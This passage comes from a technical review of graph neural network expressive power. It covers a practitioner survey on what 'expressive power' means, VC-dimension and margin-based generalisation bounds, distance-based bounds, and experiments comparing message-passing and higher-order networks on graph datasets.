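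Their comparison of trained networks with colour counts is more informative. On nearly all the graph datasets, the similarity between GIN's representations of two graphs was a better guide to whether they had the same label than the similarity between their colour counts. Training had moved graphs with the same label closer together, a benefit that no measure of separating power captures.

### What practitioners mean by expressive power

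The disagreement over Zopf's result depends partly on what "expressive power" means. Subramonian and colleagues asked 18 people who work on graph learning what the term means. Of these, 14 had experience with proofs of expressive power and 17 with testing networks on real tasks. The researchers recruited participants through social media, mailing lists, chat groups and a technology company, and asked them to pass the survey on. The sample is small and self-selected, so its averages are weak evidence about the field.

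When asked to define expressive power in their own words, 13 participants described the ability to separate non-isomorphic graphs and 6 described the ability to approximate functions on graphs. In response to a later question, 10 participants said that an expressive network should also give similar graphs similar outputs and 8 did not, a disagreement that was not apparent from their definitions.

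The Weisfeiler-Leman tests do not measure how similar two graphs are. Turning a ring of six vertices into two triangles takes four changes, deleting two edges and adding two, yet colour refinement cannot distinguish the two graphs. Removing one edge from the ring gives a path, which colour refinement distinguishes from the ring in one round. A network that matches the test can therefore give different outputs for graphs that differ by one edge and equal outputs for graphs that differ by more.

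The other questions mostly used a scale from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5.

| Question | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| How clearly is expressive power defined? | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| How consistently is it defined? | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| How relevant is it to real applications? | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| How well do measures of it predict performance on real applications? | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| How convincing are proofs that compare networks with WL tests? | 4.1 | 1.4 |

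There were too few answers to distinguish the averages for relevance and prediction from the midpoint. The top score for relevance also required a very strong claim, that more expressive power was guaranteed to improve performance on most applications. When the participants ranked their priorities in practice, generalisation came first with an average of 5.0, followed by efficiency and robustness at 4.6 each and expressive power at 4.2.

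Participants who knew the WL test also rated how often colour refinement is enough to solve common tasks. They averaged 3.1 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), close to "sometimes". Subramonian and colleagues, whose audit found ceilings of 99% or more on seven of nine benchmarks, read this average as a sign that practitioners underestimate colour refinement. But the ceilings do not measure accuracy on new graphs, so a participant who took "solve" to mean predicting accurately on new graphs could reasonably answer "sometimes".

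Subramonian and colleagues propose supplementing the WL tests with task-specific definitions, under which a network counts as expressive if it performs well on a good benchmark for the task. They suggest that the creators of such a benchmark state which abilities it is meant to test and what conclusions a high score would justify. These definitions would be closer to what users need, but they would make expressive power depend on tuning and scoring. For example, GIN's score on COLLAB fell by nearly five points when Errica and colleagues changed the cross-validation procedure, and under these definitions its expressive power would have fallen too.

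## Learning theory: does more separating power help or hurt?

Separating power determines which training labels a network can fit, but users care about its error on new graphs. The generalisation gap is the error on new graphs from the same source minus the error on the training graphs. The oldest kind of bound on this gap gets worse or stays the same as a network moves up the hierarchy. Newer bounds depend on whether the extra power suits the task.

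### Capacity and the number of separable graphs

A class of classifiers shatters a set of graphs if, for every way of labeling the graphs 0 or 1, some classifier in the class produces exactly those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, give the classical bound. If the VC dimension is $D$ and the $N$ training graphs are independent draws from the source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier in the class satisfies

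$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(eN/D)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The bound is useful only if $N$ is much larger than $D$.

*WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) determines $D$ for message passing on graphs with at most $n$ vertices and yes-or-no vertex features. For networks with $L$ layers, $D$ equals the largest number of such graphs that $L$ rounds of colour refinement can separate from one another. This number is an upper bound because a shattered set never contains two graphs that always get the same output, and it is reached because a wide enough network can simulate the test and then assign any labels to the resulting colour counts. The same argument works for k-GNNs and the test they match.

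There are 21 graphs on ten vertices in which every vertex has degree 3. A message-passing network gives them all the same output, so $D=1$ on this set. A PPGN can separate all 21, because their adjacency matrices have different eigenvalues, so $D=21$. With 1,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the gap rises from 16 to 49 percentage points.

Moving up a level increases the amount of data needed in the worst case, where the labels follow no pattern. The PPGN then learns nothing about one graph from the other 20, so it must be trained on all 21. The message-passing network assigns all 21 the same label, and a small sample is enough to estimate how often that label is right. This keeps the gap between its training and test error small, but both errors can be large. If half of the examples belong to each class, it is wrong about half the time on both training graphs and new ones.

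Regular graphs are an extreme case. In Wang and Zhang's search for BREC pairs, colour refinement separated more than 99% of the 11.7 million connected graphs on ten vertices from all the others, so a higher level would raise the VC dimension on this set by less than 1%. The bound would require many millions of training graphs at every level, so it gives almost no reason to prefer a lower level.

These results allow networks of any width. For narrow networks with $P$ parameters, $L$ layers and the activation function $\max(x,0)$, Morris and colleagues prove a bound of order $LP\log(uP)$, where $u$ is the largest number of colours in any one graph. On a graph with $n$ vertices, a test on $k$-tuples can produce up to $n^k$ colours instead of $n$, so the maximum value of $\log u$ grows by a factor of $k$.

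If the graphs can have any size, the VC dimension is unbounded even at the lowest level of the hierarchy. Morris and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width two whose VC dimension is exactly $b$ when their weights have on the order of $b$ bits. With unlimited precision, the VC dimension is infinite, and *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) shows that this holds even for one layer with a single parameter.

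### Training and test accuracy as layers are added

Morris and colleagues trained message-passing networks with zero to six layers on six datasets. For each number of layers, they compared the gap between training and test accuracy with the number of different colour counts produced by the same number of rounds. The table shows the results for three of the datasets, with gaps in percentage points.

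| Layers | ENZYMES: colour counts | Gap | MUTAGENICITY: colour counts | Gap | MCF-7: colour counts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | 7.0 | 2,819 | 1.5 | 11,533 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 595 | 14.4 | 3,624 | 8.9 | 25,417 | about 0 |
| 3 | 595 | 39.4 | 4,317 | 16.6 | 27,048 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 595 | 37.1 | 4,317 | 16.4 | 27,059 | −0.1 |

On MUTAGENICITY, the gap and the number of colour counts level off together, as the theory suggests. The other two datasets fit the theory less well. On ENZYMES, the number stops growing after one round, but the gap more than doubles afterwards. On MCF-7, the number more than doubles, but the gap stays near zero. Training accuracy there was about 92% at every depth, so the networks apparently made little use of their extra capacity.

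Test accuracy rose even as the gap grew. On MUTAGENICITY, it increased from 75.7% with no layers to 82.7% with four. In a separate experiment on ENZYMES, widening five-layer networks from 4 to 1,024 coordinates raised the gap from 6 to 45 points and test accuracy from 25% to 54%.

Adding layers adds parameters as well as rounds of colour refinement, and none of these networks can distinguish graphs that colour refinement cannot. The experiments therefore do not test what happens when a network moves up a level in the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy.

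### How far apart the classes lie

A count of separable graphs ignores how easy they are to separate. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, take this into account. Suppose a method describes each graph by a vector, all the vectors lie in a ball of radius $r$, and the convex hulls of the two classes are at least $2\lambda$ apart. (The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them.) The number $\lambda$ is the margin, and for classifiers on such data

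$$\text{VC dimension}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{r^2}{\lambda^2}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the formula is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constant factors. A learner needs more data when the vectors are more spread out and less when the classes are farther apart, regardless of the number of coordinates. Doubling the margin at the same spread divides the VC dimension by about four.

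Franks and colleagues prove this for vectors of colour counts and for message-passing networks followed by a linear classifier, provided the graphs are large enough. The result also holds if each vertex starts with a label recording whether it lies in a chosen pattern, such as a triangle. They add separating power through these labels, so their analysis does not cover k-WL itself.

The six-vertex ring and the two triangles have the same colour counts, so their vectors are identical and no margin exists. With triangle labels, the two graphs share no colours, so their vectors, when scaled to length 1, are $\sqrt2$ apart. This is the largest possible distance between vectors of that length without negative entries.

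Pattern labels can help even if colour refinement already separates every graph in the dataset. Suppose the dataset has one graph for each length $i$, consisting of a separate path of $i$ vertices and either the ring or the two triangles, chosen by a coin toss. The task is to tell which was chosen. The graphs all have different sizes, so colour refinement separates them, but their colours contain no information about the class. A classifier that uses only these colours can memorise the training graphs but can only guess on a new length. Adding triangle labels lets it identify the class for any length.

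Franks and colleagues proved that such datasets exist and generated some, each containing 1,000 graphs with 16 to 128 vertices. Colour counts and message-passing networks scored between 37% and 49% on test graphs, but both scored 100% with pattern labels.

More power can also shrink the margin. Suppose two graphs each have ten vertices of a colour they share and ten of a colour the other graph lacks. Scaled to length 1, their vectors of colour counts are a distance of 1 apart. Now suppose new labels split each unshared colour into two colours of five vertices. The shared colour then makes up a larger part of each scaled vector, and the distance falls to about 0.82. The margin $\lambda$ is half the distance, so $1/\lambda^2$ rises from 4 to 6.

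Finer colours never bring two graphs closer under a related kernel that adds up the smaller of the two graphs' counts for each colour. Franks and colleagues show that the extra separating power then increases the margin, and so helps, if the smallest increase in squared distance between graphs of different classes exceeds the largest increase between graphs of the same class.

The tests on real data, with all vertex labels removed, gave mixed results. On PROTEINS, adding labels for cycles of three to six vertices reduced the average margin from 0.090 to 0.050. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from 12 to 27 points, and test accuracy fell from 68.1% to 64.9%. On ENZYMES, adding labels for cycles of three and four vertices also reduced the margin, from 0.023 to 0.020, but test accuracy rose from 34.1% to 40.6%.

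They also generated random graphs with 20 vertices, where the class is the number of 4-cycles.

| Edge probability | Test accuracy, colours only | Test accuracy with 4-cycle labels | Margin with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.3% | 99.9% | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 98.2% | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 78.9% | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 7.3% | 0.002 |

With labels, training accuracy was 100% in every row, so the gap between training and test accuracy grows as the margin shrinks. The margin does not explain the last drop, from 79% to 7%. Denser graphs have more 4-cycles, so they probably produce more classes, with fewer examples of each. The labels also mark exactly the pattern that defines the classes, so this test favours added power.

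If we set the unknown constant in the bound to 1 as a rough check on tightness, the margin on ENZYMES gives a VC dimension of about 1,900, over three times the number of graphs in the dataset. The bound is therefore too loose to predict the error there, though it can still suggest which of two methods will generalise better. Franks and colleagues also prove that training approaches the largest margin, but only for linear networks and an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent.

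### Distances in place of same or different

A graded test replaces the yes-or-no answer of colour refinement with a distance between graphs. A simple one-round version pairs off the vertices of two graphs to make the sum of the differences in degree as small as possible, and uses that sum as the distance. The six-vertex ring is then at distance 0 from two disjoint triangles, 2 from the six-vertex path and 8 from a star with five leaves.

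The tree mover's distance of Chuang and Jegelka extends this to more rounds. It takes the trees that colour refinement unfolds around each vertex and matches those of one graph with those of the other so that the total difference between matched trees is as small as possible.

Böker, Levie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, study such distances on graphons, the limits of growing dense graphs. They show that several definitions agree on which graphons are close. Two graphons are close exactly when all trees up to some size have nearly equal densities in both. The density of a tree $T$ in a graph $G$ with $n$ vertices is $\hom(T,G)/n^{|T|}$, the fraction of maps from the vertices of $T$ to those of $G$ that preserve edges. The tree result is a quantitative version of the theorem that colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs when every tree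 has equally many homomorphisms into both.

Distances improve the bounds because a network with moderate weights gives similar graphs similar outputs. If its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance, the loss is nearly constant within a small ball of graphs. We can then count balls instead of separable graphs. In the version that Vasileiou and colleagues present, suppose $K$ cells cover all labelled graphs, the loss varies by at most $\varepsilon$ within a cell and never exceeds 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

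$$|\text{gap}|\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The chemical dataset NCI1 has 4,110 compounds and 4,039 different colour counts. If each colour count needs its own cell, the square-root term is 1.17 for $\delta=0.05$, which makes the bound useless because the error cannot exceed 1. If 100 cells were enough, the term would be 0.19, but $\varepsilon$ grows as the cells get larger.

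A suitable distance must place graphs close enough together for finitely many balls to cover them, yet far enough apart that the network's output never changes too steeply. *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (Rauchwerger et al., 2024) gives such a distance for graphs of every size with real-valued vertex features. *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) improves how a related bound depends on the number of balls and allows two identical graphs to have different labels.

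Both apply to message passing, and the number of balls, though finite, can far exceed the number of examples in any dataset. Dense-graph distances also suit molecules poorly. In a molecule with 100 atoms and 100 bonds, the density of a single edge is only 0.02, and it tends to 0 as such molecules grow. Large molecules with different structures can therefore be close under these distances.

### Bounds that cover higher-order networks

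In *Graph Representational Learning* (2025), Maskey, Paolino and colleagues extend distance-based bounds to k-GNNs and to message passing with pattern counts. They transform each graph so that colour refinement on the new graph simulates the stronger test, then take the tree mover's distance between the transformed graphs. The distance therefore depends on the test chosen.

Let $\xi$ be the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph. If the probability of each class changes only gradually with distance, their bound has the form

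$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error with a margin}+O\big(\text{complexity term}+C\,\xi\big).$$

The constant $C$ limits how quickly class probabilities and network outputs can change. The complexity term depends on the weights, the width and the largest degree, and shrinks as the number of training graphs grows.

The effect of extra power depends on $\xi$. Suppose the labels depend on cycles of length 3 and 4. If a network also receives counts of longer cycles, these count toward the distance between graphs, so the distance from test graphs to training graphs can only grow or stay the same, and so can the bound. A network without the 4-cycle counts keeps $\xi$ smaller but may not fit the training labels. By this reasoning, the best network captures exactly the patterns the labels depend on. However, these are upper bounds, and a network with a worse bound may still make fewer errors.

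Maskey and colleagues tested this on random graphs labeled by whether the number of 3-cycles and 4-cycles is above the median. Every network reached more than 99% accuracy on the training graphs.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9% |
| With counts of 3-cycles | 86.6% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 4 | 97.9% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
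| Local 2-WL network | 85.4% |
| Local 2-FWL network | 84.5% |

Giving the network the right counts improved accuracy most, and giving it unnecessary ones lowered accuracy by about one point. The last three networks are powerful enough to count both kinds of cycle, but evidently did not learn to do so reliably from these examples. Their accuracy falls slightly as their power grows, but the drops are close to the variation between runs.

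Maskey and colleagues describe the seven networks as increasingly expressive in this order, but that cannot be strictly right, because message passing with triangle counts separates the 16-vertex graphs $G$ and $H$ and the basic subgraph network does not. The table is therefore better evidence that choosing suitable features helps than that moving up the hierarchy generally hurts.

Maskey and colleagues' main experiments on real molecules used ordinary message passing. Accuracy fell as test graphs got further from the training set, and the bound rose along with the measured gap. The bound was on the order of $10^4$, compared with $10^{16}$ for an earlier bound that did not use distances. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, neither bound limits the error. They therefore call their bounds qualitative guidelines, and add that the distance that matters for a given task is often unknown and can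 take a lot of computation to find.
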